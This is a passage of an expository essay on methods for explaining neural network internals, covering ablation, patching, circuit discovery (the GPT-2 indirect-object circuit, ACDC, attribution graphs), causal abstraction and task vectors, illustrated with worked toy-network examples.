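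In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) directly tested whether compensating components switch on after a removal. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the strength of this signal, λ, rather than simply removing it. At λ = 1 a neuron has its ordinary value, at −1 it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and at 0 it is halfway between the two. They then measured how much each later component, such as a single neuron, contributed to the verdict.

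A backup that switches on would stay at its resting level until the signal became weak enough, and then rise. The contributions instead followed a roughly straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is the slope. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, so they supported the verdict more as the signal got weaker. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights and conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that existed before the intervention.

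This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these models, but it comes from only one task and from components chosen for their visible connection to words such as "true" and "false". A component with a negative slope can still support the answer in an ordinary run. If own is 3 and γ is −1, the component adds 2 in the ordinary run and 3 when the signal is neutral. Such a component is better described as a backup that was already helping.

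That description fits a much-studied case in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed three heads that help the model choose the right one of two names. The model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding these backups at their ordinary outputs lowered the preference by a further 0.57. Holding the backups fixed is the same kind of experiment as holding d at 0, except that their ordinary outputs were not 0.

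Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely idle backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in every measurement that tests one component at a time in the intact model. They therefore rank components by how much the effect of removing each one grows after the main components are removed. On other groups of heads and other tasks, this ranking agreed only weakly with the repair they measured (average rank correlation of about 0.12).

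Backups and erasers can also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. These heads fetch information from earlier in the text. As they were removed, backup heads contributed more and more, while other heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so. When the experimenters blocked only the direct route from the retrieval heads to these later heads, the suppression heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads did not respond. The two groups therefore seem to react to different things.

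Self-repair is sometimes a general reaction to disturbance, as the rescaling effect shows, but it can also depend on what the removed part had computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found this dependence in an image model by comparing the removal of parts with unrelated changes of the same size. Similarly, when Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, their method no longer found the documented backups.

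### Causal chains that break

We can also misjudge a state by assuming that causal dependence is transitive. In a second example that Mueller takes from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks, and ducking saves the hiker's life. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder.

The original toy network contains the same pattern. The amount the eraser subtracts from slot c depends on c, and the output depends on the eraser, because the output becomes 5 when the eraser is removed. Yet the output does not depend on c. A researcher who tests each link separately and joins the results into a path will include c by mistake.

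Mueller, drawing on Halpern, says that a causal chain is guaranteed to hold if every path from the first state to the last passes through the middle one, and the first state can set the middle one to each of its possible values. Single neurons and heads rarely meet this condition because many paths bypass them. Mueller therefore recommends treating each arrow in a circuit diagram as a claim only about the two nodes it connects.

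But keeping only states whose removal changes the output leaves gaps in explanations. In the small model Pythia-70M, earlier researchers had found a feature that helps continue a numbered list with "4" after "3". Their circuit contained nothing leading to this feature. Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's own activation as the thing to explain, and found a chain of earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. An explanation of how the model recognises the list needs these states, even if none of them passes a test based on the final output.

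### States that never occur in ordinary runs

In the examples so far, interventions have mostly missed causes, but they can also point to false ones. Suppose step 2 of the original toy network has an extra rule that, if c is greater than 3, adds the excess to b. In ordinary runs c is 0 or 3, so the rule never applies. If an experimenter sets c to 5 when x is 1, step 2 adds 2 to b and the output rises from 2 to 4. The experiment shows that c can affect the output, but not that it does so in ordinary runs.

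Craver and colleagues' matching requirement excludes this experiment because 5 is outside c's ordinary range. Real experiments can break the requirement in ways that are harder to notice. Mueller gives an example from Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Mean ablation moves them to the centre of the circle, where each neuron's value is ordinary by itself but no input produces the combination.

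Zero ablation can go wrong even when it seems to remove a signal. Suppose a neuron is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. Ahmad and colleagues calculate the strength of the signal after someone sets the neuron to a value v as

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint, 2, and Δ is the other statement's value minus this one's. For the true statement Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2. The intervention has pushed the signal well past the value for a false statement. For the false statement Δ is 2 and λ is +2, so the same intervention doubles the signal it was meant to remove. Setting the neuron to 2 would remove the difference in both cases.

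One response is to check whether a patched state looks ordinary. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, takes this idea from *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). It records a component's activations on normal inputs, computes their mean μ and covariance Σ, and measures how far a patched activation h is from them:

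D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The library flags a patch if its distance is above 2. It treats a flagged patch as harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference between the runs, and as possibly misleading otherwise.

Such a check catches values like c = 5, but it would miss the problem with setting the two neurons to the centre of their circle, because the centre is the mean and so has a distance of 0. The size of an effect is also a poor guide to whether it is real, because setting an important state to an unusual value will have a large effect too. Holding a backup fixed can reveal a missed cause, but it also creates an unusual condition. In the preempted network, a and d are never both 0 when x is 1. We know how step 2 handles that combination, but we would have to test how a language model handles an equivalent one.

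### Patching along a dormant path

The dispute over subspace patching, which copies only part of an activation vector between runs, concerns a less obvious version of this problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that such a patch can make a model behave as if some property had changed, even when the patched part normally has no effect on the output. The patch does this by activating a pathway that is usually dormant.

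We can build a case like this from the original toy network by adding a slot e that is always 0 after step 1. Step 2 now writes b = 2a + (4/3)e, where the fraction is chosen only to make the numbers come out evenly, and step 3 erases e along with the others. In ordinary runs, c varies with x but has no effect on the output. Changing e could change the output, but e stays at 0 in these runs.

Now consider the direction in which c and e rise by equal amounts. When x is 1, the pair (c, e) is (3, 0), which we can split into two parts:

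(3, 0) = (1.5, 1.5) + (1.5, −1.5)

When x is 0, both parts are zero. If we copy only the first part into the run with x = 0, e becomes 1.5, step 2 writes 2 into b, and the output is 2. The recovery is 1, the same as for a itself. The direction also passes the test for necessity. If we remove the first part from the run with x = 1, e becomes −1.5, b becomes 2 − 2 = 0, and the output is 0.

| What we copy from the run with x = 1 into the run with x = 0 | Output |
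|---|---|
| a | 2 |
| The equal part of c and e | 2 |
| c alone | 0 |
| e alone | 0 |
| c and e together | 0 |

The network uses a, although the usual tests suggest that it stores x in the equal part of c and e. In the last row, copying half of what c and e contain restores the whole behaviour, but copying all of it has no effect. Copying half works only because it gives e a value that e never otherwise has.

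Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. A method that looks for illusions in this sense would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the patches.

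If the first objection is right, finding a dormant part in a patched direction isn't enough to reject an explanation. The second objection is about how often the problem occurs with a careful procedure. The toy case shows that the problem can occur even when a patch passes in both directions, and neither objection rules this out. Makelov and colleagues didn't claim that subspace patching is unsuitable in general, but their argument still implies that researchers should gather more evidence before including a direction in an explanation. They should check that the direction varies in ordinary runs in the way the patch varies it, and that patching the whole component has a similar effect. Ahmad and colleagues still described the matter as contested in 2026.

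### Which claims the evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks by the three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation. Claims about why a model refuses some requests can sit on any of the three. On the lowest rung, association, the claim is that certain activations predict refusal. On the middle rung, intervention, the claim is that changing those activations changes the model's average refusal rate over the tested prompts. On the top rung, counterfactual, the claim is that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered.

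Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. On this view, activation patching shows that changing a set of components is enough to shift the output on the tested prompts. It doesn't show that the model needs those components for a particular answer, or that no other set would work as well. Joshi and colleagues say that a claim of necessity requires a model that specifies what is held fixed. They compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods used to support them, and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence justified. Because this judgement depends on how one interprets words such as "encodes", they take the result as a sign of loose terminology rather than unreliable findings.

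Joshi and colleagues also say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is too pessimistic for claims about activations, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and observe the output. The claim is more convincing for concepts, because an activation changed to alter "refusal" may also carry other information.

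For a single activation, it is hard to state the counterfactual precisely enough. In the preempted toy network, "without a, the output would have been 0" is true if d is held at 0 and false if d is allowed to change. Both experiments are valid and easy to run. Holding d at 0 shows that a produced this output, and letting d change shows that the network could have produced it without a.

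## How large must an effect be, and do different analyses agree?

Changing almost any activation in a language model changes the output at least slightly. An explanation that listed every activation with an effect would leave out almost nothing, so researchers need a rule for which effects to ignore. If two sensible rules pick out different activations, researchers also need to ask whether the disagreement comes from the network or from the analysis.

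### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured how far the model's raw score for the right name exceeded its score for the other name. The average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

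Working back from the output with path patching, they found 26 attention heads, out of the model's 144, that together carry out a simple procedure. The heads find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They fall into seven classes:

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Records, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
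| Duplicate token | Attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name is repeated |
| Induction | Gives the same signal, using the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Passes the signal to the end of the sentence, so that the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | Attends to a name and lowers its score |
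| Backup name mover | Raises the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The last two classes may not belong in the explanation. The negative name movers work against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident when it is wrong. The researchers found the backup heads only because they removed all three name movers and the score difference fell by just 5%. They then picked the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the removal.

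### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To judge the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average taken from similar sentences containing three different names. In those sentences no name is repeated, so the average keeps the grammar but not the information that the task needs. Let F be the average score difference after such a replacement, M the whole model, C the circuit, and K any set of heads within the circuit. The circuit should meet three criteria:

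- *Faithfulness*: the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness*: the two still perform alike after we remove the same heads from both, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every K.
- *Minimality*: every head v in the circuit matters in at least one condition, so for some K, removing v as well as K makes a large difference to F(C).

The overdetermined version of the toy network shows why faithfulness isn't enough. In that version, step 1 writes x into both a and d, and step 2 writes twice the larger value into b.

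| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes |
| a and d | yes | yes | yes |
| a, c and d | yes | yes | no |

The first circuit gives the right output but fails completeness when K is a. Without a, the circuit is empty and outputs 0, while the network still has d and outputs 2. The third circuit fails minimality because removing c never changes the output.

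In GPT-2 small, the circuit's score difference fell short of the model's by 0.46, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues compared it with a naive circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, and which fell only 0.1 short. The naive circuit is therefore slightly more faithful by this measure, even though it omits known influences. Leaving out heads that help lowers the score difference and leaving out heads that oppose raises it, so omissions can cancel.

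Completeness is much harder to test because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and the researchers could only sample them. When they removed random sets of heads, or a whole class at a time, the circuit's score difference stayed close to the model's, whereas the naive circuit's did not. But when they built sets head by head to maximise the gap between circuit and model, one set produced a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original score difference. The 26 heads therefore fail the completeness test, and the sets that reveal this mix several classes and have no obvious interpretation. The naive circuit did about as badly in this search.

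Every head passed the minimality test, meaning that it changed the score by at least 1% of the original difference in at least one condition. The 1% cut-off is not based on any property of the model, and a stricter one would remove some heads.

Completeness also requires more than we need to explain the ordinary output. In the preempted version of the toy network, d stays at 0 unless a is missing, so it contributes nothing in an ordinary run. We must still include d, because the network still works when a is removed, but a circuit without d does not. That makes sense if we want to explain why an ability withstands damage.

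All three scores depend on the parts of the model that the experimenters left alone. Wang and colleagues kept the MLPs in place throughout. Removing every MLP after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads are nearly sufficient only when the MLPs are present.

### A threshold for each connection

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced this manual search with a program called ACDC. The user supplies prompts that produce the behaviour, corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. The program then works as follows:

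1. It starts with the whole network as its circuit, H, and visits the parts in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each part v, it takes one incoming connection w → v and gives it the value from the corrupted prompt.
3. It compares the circuit's output with that of the full network, G, before and after this change.
4. It removes the connection for good if the match has worsened by less than τ.
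5. It repeats this for the other connections into v, and then moves on to the next part.

To measure the mismatch D, the program uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the full network gives each possible next token a probability p and the circuit gives it q, then

D(G‖H) = Σ p log(p / q)

which is 0 when the two agree exactly. The rule in step 4 is to remove the connection if

D(G‖H without w → v) − D(G‖H) < τ

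One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

Because the program removes connections one at a time, its result can depend on the order. In the overdetermined toy network, if the program first tests the connection from a to step 2, the output stays at 2 because d is still connected, so the program removes that connection. When it then tests the connection from d, the output falls to 0, so it keeps that one. If it tests the connection from d first, it keeps the one from a instead. The two orders give different circuits for the same network. Conmy and colleagues report one case in their experiments where the order affected the result.

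Small losses also add up. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia models. In the circuits they used for choosing thresholds, the final divergence from the full model was between about 150 and 1,150 times the threshold. A low threshold for each connection therefore doesn't guarantee that the circuit is close to the full model. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of two or three.

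The measure matters as well as the threshold. When ACDC used the score difference between the names, it missed the negative name movers, because removing a head that works against the right answer increases that difference and so counts as an improvement. When it used the divergence, it found them, but only at very small thresholds. The choice of replacement value could matter even more. On two small transformers that researchers had built to run known programs, ACDC did badly when it patched in values from corrupted inputs, but recovered the exact circuit at any threshold above zero when it patched in zeros. Zeros worked better on these two networks even though resample ablation usually keeps states closer to their ordinary range.

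How much computation to include also depends on how much of the output we want to explain. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimated which subgraph of a given size best approximates a model's full output. A small subgraph, mostly from early layers, could reconstruct the model's most probable next tokens. Someone who only wants to know why a model ranked those tokens highest can accept a much smaller circuit than someone who wants to account for every probability.

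### Pruning an attribution graph

Attribution graphs, like the one for Dallas and Austin, need a cut-off too, but they connect features instead of heads. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. The replacement model's substitute for the MLPs is called a cross-layer transcoder. For a given prompt, the analysis then goes roughly like this:

1. Run the original model and record where each attention head attends and how much each rescaling step divides by.
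2. Run the substitute with these quantities fixed at their recorded values. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features.
3. Wherever the substitute's output differs from that of the original MLPs, add an *error node* that supplies the difference.
4. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on every later feature and on the scores of the output tokens.
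5. Remove the nodes and connections that contribute little to the output.

A rule for step 5 has to count indirect effects, or it would undervalue early states. It also needs a way to combine effects with opposite signs. In the original toy network with x = 1, the routes from c contribute +3 and −3 to the output, and the routes from a contribute +1, +2 and −1. If the rule adds these numbers with their signs, a scores 2 and c scores 0, so the rule drops c. If it adds their absolute values, a scores 4 and c scores 6, so a rule that kept the largest contributors until they made up 60% of the total would keep only c.

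Error nodes stand for computation that the features fail to capture. The graph includes their effects on later features but not their causes, which *circuit-tracer*, a software library for the method, does not calculate. If much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes, the graph explains little.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out effects that work by changing where heads attend. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, for example, help by changing where the name movers attend. A graph that takes attention as given would show the name movers copying "Mary", but not what stopped them from copying "John". Some of the most important states in that circuit would appear to have little effect, and no pruning threshold could recover their main effect.

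### Comparing the methods

Researchers have built benchmarks to compare methods for finding circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG had the best average score on one of these, MIB (2025), and that other gradient-based methods came close. Their own comparison favoured ACDC instead. They gave EAP-IG and ACDC the same limit on circuit size and measured how much of the full model's accuracy each circuit preserved. In the Pythia models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits preserved 79–99% and EAP-IG's only 2–15%.

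One reason may be that EAP-IG scores each connection separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which don't always form a path from input to output. This result covers only one task and one range of circuit sizes, so it doesn't overturn the benchmark, but it suggests that the method that does best on average may do very badly in a particular case.

Scores also depend on what the test leaves intact. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head A to head B. An edge-level test keeps that connection and corrupts A's other connections. A source-level test keeps everything that A sends out, including through connections outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level tests raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, and say that most studies test circuits in roughly this way.

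They also mention a 2025 analysis that found gradient-based scores vary greatly from input to input. This is unsurprising, since the derivative in a nonlinear network can be large at one input and zero at another. The averaging in EAP-IG reduces the problem, but the average can still differ from one pair of inputs to another.

### Causal abstraction

The rules so far leave out states with small effects. *Causal abstraction* instead counts a simpler model as an explanation of a network if every intervention on the network has a matching intervention on the simpler model that produces a matching result. This test can leave out even states with large effects, if the simpler model gets the right results without them.

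Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The simple model has three steps:

1. B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and 0 otherwise.
2. B₂ is 1 if the last two inputs are equal, and 0 otherwise.
3. The answer is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise.

The network has two hidden layers of four neurons. The first two neurons of the first layer compute

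H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  and  H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

and the other two do the same for x₃ and x₄. If the first two inputs are equal, H₁ and H₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two neurons is 1. We can therefore match B₁ to this pair of neurons, with B₁ = 1 when H₁ = H₂, and match B₂ to the other pair.

To test the match, take the input 1, 1, 1, 0. The simple model has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so its answer is 0. Now copy H₁ and H₂ from a run whose first two inputs are 1 and 0. The matching intervention sets B₁ to 0, which makes the simple model's answer 1, and the network's output changes in the same way. In general, if τ translates the network's states into the simple model's, and ω translates the interventions, then for every intervention i that the test covers,

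τ(network's run under i) = simple model's run under ω(i)

When there are too many interventions to try, researchers measure the proportion on which the two agree, called interchange intervention accuracy.

The explanation leaves out the second hidden layer, although the output depends on it. It also leaves out which of the first two inputs was larger, because the later steps treat both cases alike. The translation must cover at least the values that occur on ordinary inputs, so the test includes interventions that meet Craver and colleagues' matching requirement.

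### When the mapping does the work

The test becomes too easy if we can choose any translation we like. Philosophers faced this problem when they tried to say what makes a physical system run a particular program. Early accounts required only some mapping from the system's states to the program's. Geiger and colleagues recount how a series of arguments convinced many people that stricter conditions were needed, because this requirement made it trivial to claim that a system runs a program.

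A variation on their example shows how the problem affects transient states. Suppose the first layer copies the four inputs, and the last step looks up the answer in a table of 16 rows. We can still match B₁ to the first two copies by checking whether they are equal. Copying that pair from another run changes the output exactly as changing B₁ would, so the simple model passes every test. But the explanation now contains an intermediate state that the network never holds, because we compared the first two inputs ourselves in the translation.

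One remedy is to allow only very simple translations, much as researchers prefer simple probes. In the original network, H₁ + H₂ is 0 or 1, so we can read B₁ from a sum. We cannot determine whether two raw inputs are equal by comparing a weighted sum of them with a single cut-off, so this restriction separates the two cases. However, we would miss a state that a network computes but stores in a more complicated form.

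We also have to restrict the interventions. Geiger and colleagues describe a model in which D₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, while D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output doesn't depend on D₁, so D₁ is a sterile effect, like c in the toy network. But we can also describe the same states using B₁, which equals D₁, and B₂, which is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. Described this way, the model is the original three-step one, in which B₁ affects the answer.

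For example, if all four inputs are 1, then D₁, D₂ and the answer are all 1. Setting D₁ to 0 leaves the answer at 1, but setting B₁ to 0 changes the answer to 0 because it also changes how the model computes D₂. So a sterile effect was classed as a component only because we treated a compound change as an intervention on one state.

Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about which mappings to allow are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. Testing predictions on new runs is a sensible check on a mapping fitted to a particular set of runs, because the mapping may fail on new ones. It doesn't help with the copying network, where the simple model's predictions are perfect. Explanations that mention internal states need both good prediction of the output and a limit on how much the mapping may compute.

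### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass the usual tests when a network is small enough to test every candidate. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in two directions.

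They first ran every possible subset of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for computing XOR and looking for places in the network where they might be running. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

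As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network then had fewer neurons to spare for each gate.

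Some of this variety comes from how the search for circuits worked, which makes it less troubling. The search accepted any subset that gave the right answers, so it could count the same circuit again with idle parts added, such as *a* alone and *a* with *c*. It also tested only whether a circuit works alone. In the overdetermined toy network, *a*, *d* and the two together would each count as a perfect circuit, but it would still be correct to say that in the ordinary run both slots hold *x* and step 2 takes the larger.

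The multiple readings have a similar source. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2, but we have to describe it using only two values. The neuron looks like an OR gate if we draw the line between 0 and 1, and like an AND gate if we draw it between 1 and 2. Both readings pass if the later steps also fit, even though we know the neuron computes a sum, which two values are too coarse to capture.

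Still, Méloux and colleagues are right that researchers usually report one circuit and one interpretation, and that the usual tests don't show that either is unique. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers alone of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They can't enumerate the circuits in a language model, so nobody knows how the number grows at that scale.

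### Unstable findings and unstable states

Two analyses can disagree even when the mechanism is stable. A *finding* is unstable if it changes with the method, threshold, sample or random starting point while the network stays the same, whereas a *state* is unstable if it changes between inputs or runs while the analysis stays the same. A state that takes a different value on every input can still produce a stable finding, as the state *a* does in the toy network. Conversely, ACDC can return different circuits for the overdetermined version of that network, although its states behave identically each time.

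Bayat Makou and colleagues designed their study to tell these apart in real models. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. For example, after A B C D, some other tokens and then A B C, the model should predict D. The researchers drew tokens from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixture. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five models, producing 75 circuits.

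Circuits for rarer tokens were systematically larger, and different bands yielded different connections, but other results suggest that these differences do not reflect different mechanisms. A circuit specialised for rare tokens should work best on rare tokens, yet connections found in only one band also helped in the others. The connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest, and internal states from one band could replace those from another. New samples from the same band also gave different circuits, which suggests that the program returns one of many equally good subgraphs.

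A negative result is convincing only if the tests could have found a real difference. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. In six of the models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. On the copying task, the tests could have missed an advantage of less than one to three percentage points in accuracy, and the researchers did not test individual token positions or features. Within those limits, the mechanism apparently stayed the same even though the circuits varied.

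This is not always true. Bayat Makou and colleagues mention other work in which models used different internal computations to repeat text in similar ways. We can't tell which case applies by comparing circuit diagrams, so we have to test each circuit on the inputs used to find the others.

Findings about features can be unstable too. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large set, and researchers treat each direction as a feature. Its training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Barez and colleagues list features that differ between seeds among the method's failure modes. Changing the seed doesn't change the activations, so this instability is in the finding.

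Even if different seeds produce the same feature, the network may not use all of it. After step 1 of the toy network, the slots always hold (x, 0, 3x). A method that learns only to rebuild these values needs just one direction, (1, 0, 3), and would find it from any seed. That feature combines a, which the network uses, with c, which it doesn't, and only an intervention can separate them.

### One true decomposition or several?

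In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the One True Decomposition, the assumption that a network has a single correct set of parts. People who worry about unstable features usually make this assumption and think a better method would find those parts. The paper's example is feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder finds more, finer-grained features or fewer, coarser ones depending on the experimenter's choices. This looks like a defect only if one level of detail is the right one.

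Biologists rarely demand a single correct way to decompose a system. They may treat a neuron's firing as a single activity when they explain a reflex, but as a mechanism with channels that open and close when they explain the firing itself. Williams and colleagues recommend the same pluralism for neural networks. They argue that a decomposition should be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

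Pluralism is convincing when explanations differ in detail or purpose. An account of GPT-2 small that mentions only the three-step procedure and one that lists all 26 heads can both be right. Pluralism can't reconcile explanations that contradict each other about the same thing. Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the behaviour and the standards the same for all their candidates. Many of those explanations therefore can't be true together, even if any one of them would predict the network's answers well enough. Likewise, c doesn't help the toy network double its input, whatever the purpose of the explanation, although someone who only wants to monitor the input could use c.

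Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin from a contradiction of this kind, in which two research teams gave incompatible accounts of how the same model performs the same task. They propose to choose between such accounts by their *explanatory virtues*, the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Besides accuracy on the observations already made, they give most weight to three:

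- *Simplicity*, which they measure in several ways, such as the number of things an explanation mentions or the length of its description.
- *Fruitfulness*, which is success in predicting observations made later.
- Being *hard to vary*, so that no small change to the explanation improves the balance of accuracy and complexity.

They express the last virtue with a score,

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

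and call an explanation hard to vary if no slight modification scores higher. The score gives the right verdict on c. Adding c and its erasure to an explanation of the doubling makes it more complex and no more accurate, so the score falls.

In the overdetermined version, which explanation scores better depends on which runs we include. If we include only ordinary runs, "step 2 doubles a" predicts every output and is simpler than an explanation that also mentions d. If we include a run with a removed, the simple explanation predicts 0 but the network outputs 2, so the fuller explanation scores better. We have to choose the runs based on what we want to explain, because the score doesn't determine which ones an explanation should cover. Here, an explanation of what produced the output should mention d, even though we could never detect its role from ordinary outputs alone.

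Simplicity is a limited guide to choosing between explanations. Different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently, and Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that we should reject an explanation just because it has one more node than an entirely different one.

Fruitfulness is more useful for choosing between circuits, because a circuit can predict failures that nobody has looked for. If the model finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated, as Wang and colleagues' circuit implies, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. The rate was only 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John instead, so the extra sentence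 alone didn't cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit methods poorly for fruitfulness, and also for *unification*, because researchers tend to explain each task separately. They prefer compact proofs, which use an explanation to guarantee that a model's accuracy is at least a certain level. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee or a shorter calculation. Leaving out something important prevents a tight guarantee, and including irrelevant states makes the calculation longer. Nobody yet knows how to obtain informative guarantees for much larger models.

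## Must a component be stable, and are the weights the stable part?

In the toy network, the value in slot a changes with the input, and step 3 erases it in every run. But the output is always twice the value a holds when step 2 reads it. Requiring a component to be stable could therefore mean that its state must last or keep its value, or that its effect must be reliable. Only the requirement of a reliable effect matters much for explanation.

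### Lasting states and stable relations

The philosopher James Woodward, whose account of interventions Craver adopted, calls a causal relation stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. Background conditions are everything in the situation other than the cause and the effect. A relation is more stable if it holds under a wider range of these conditions.

Roland Barthes was hit by a truck after a lunch with Mitterrand, and both the lunch and the collision were causes of his death. The collision has a stable relation to injury, because a truck that hits a pedestrian at speed will injure him on almost any street and in any weather. The lunch led to his death only because of the exact timing, so that relation is unstable.

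How stable a relation is doesn't depend on how long the state lasts. Suppose we give the toy network a second input y, a whole number from 0 to 9, and a new slot g that isn't part of the final sum. Step 1 writes g = x, and no step erases it. Step 3 adds g to b, but only if y is 7. When x is 1, setting the short-lived a to 0 after step 1 lowers the output by 2 for every value of y, so its effect is stable. Setting g to 0 lowers the output by 1 when y is 7 and otherwise changes nothing, so g has a fragile effect even though it lasts to the end.

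If x is 1 and y is 7, the output is 3, and an explanation of that output has to mention g. Its effect is no less real for depending on y. But an explanation of how the network treats x in general needs relations that hold for most values of y, so it should mention g only as an exception. Stability is therefore a condition for generalising from one run to others, and not a condition for being a component in that run. (The dispute over whether mechanisms must be regular has a similar answer.)

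### Moving a task from one prompt to another

In-context learning is a good test of this in real models, because researchers have taken short-lived states produced by some prompts and inserted them into many other contexts.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with "Yellow". They proposed that the early layers turn the examples S into a vector θ at the last arrow, and that the later layers apply θ to the query x, which here is "Corn":

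θ = A(S), output = f(x; θ)

An ordinary run can't confirm this, because the early layers could also use the query and the later layers could also use the examples directly. The researchers therefore took θ from a prompt that ended with a different query, such as "Plum →", and patched it into a run on "Corn →" alone. That run had no examples, and θ contained no information about corn.

The experiments covered 18 simple tasks on models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The patched runs kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples, whereas without examples or a patch the models reached only 10–20%. The patched vector also usually overrode conflicting examples in the prompt. When the prompt gave examples of the past tense and the patch came from a prompt about "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of conflicting tasks, it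 followed the patch 77% and 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information:

1. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate a task.
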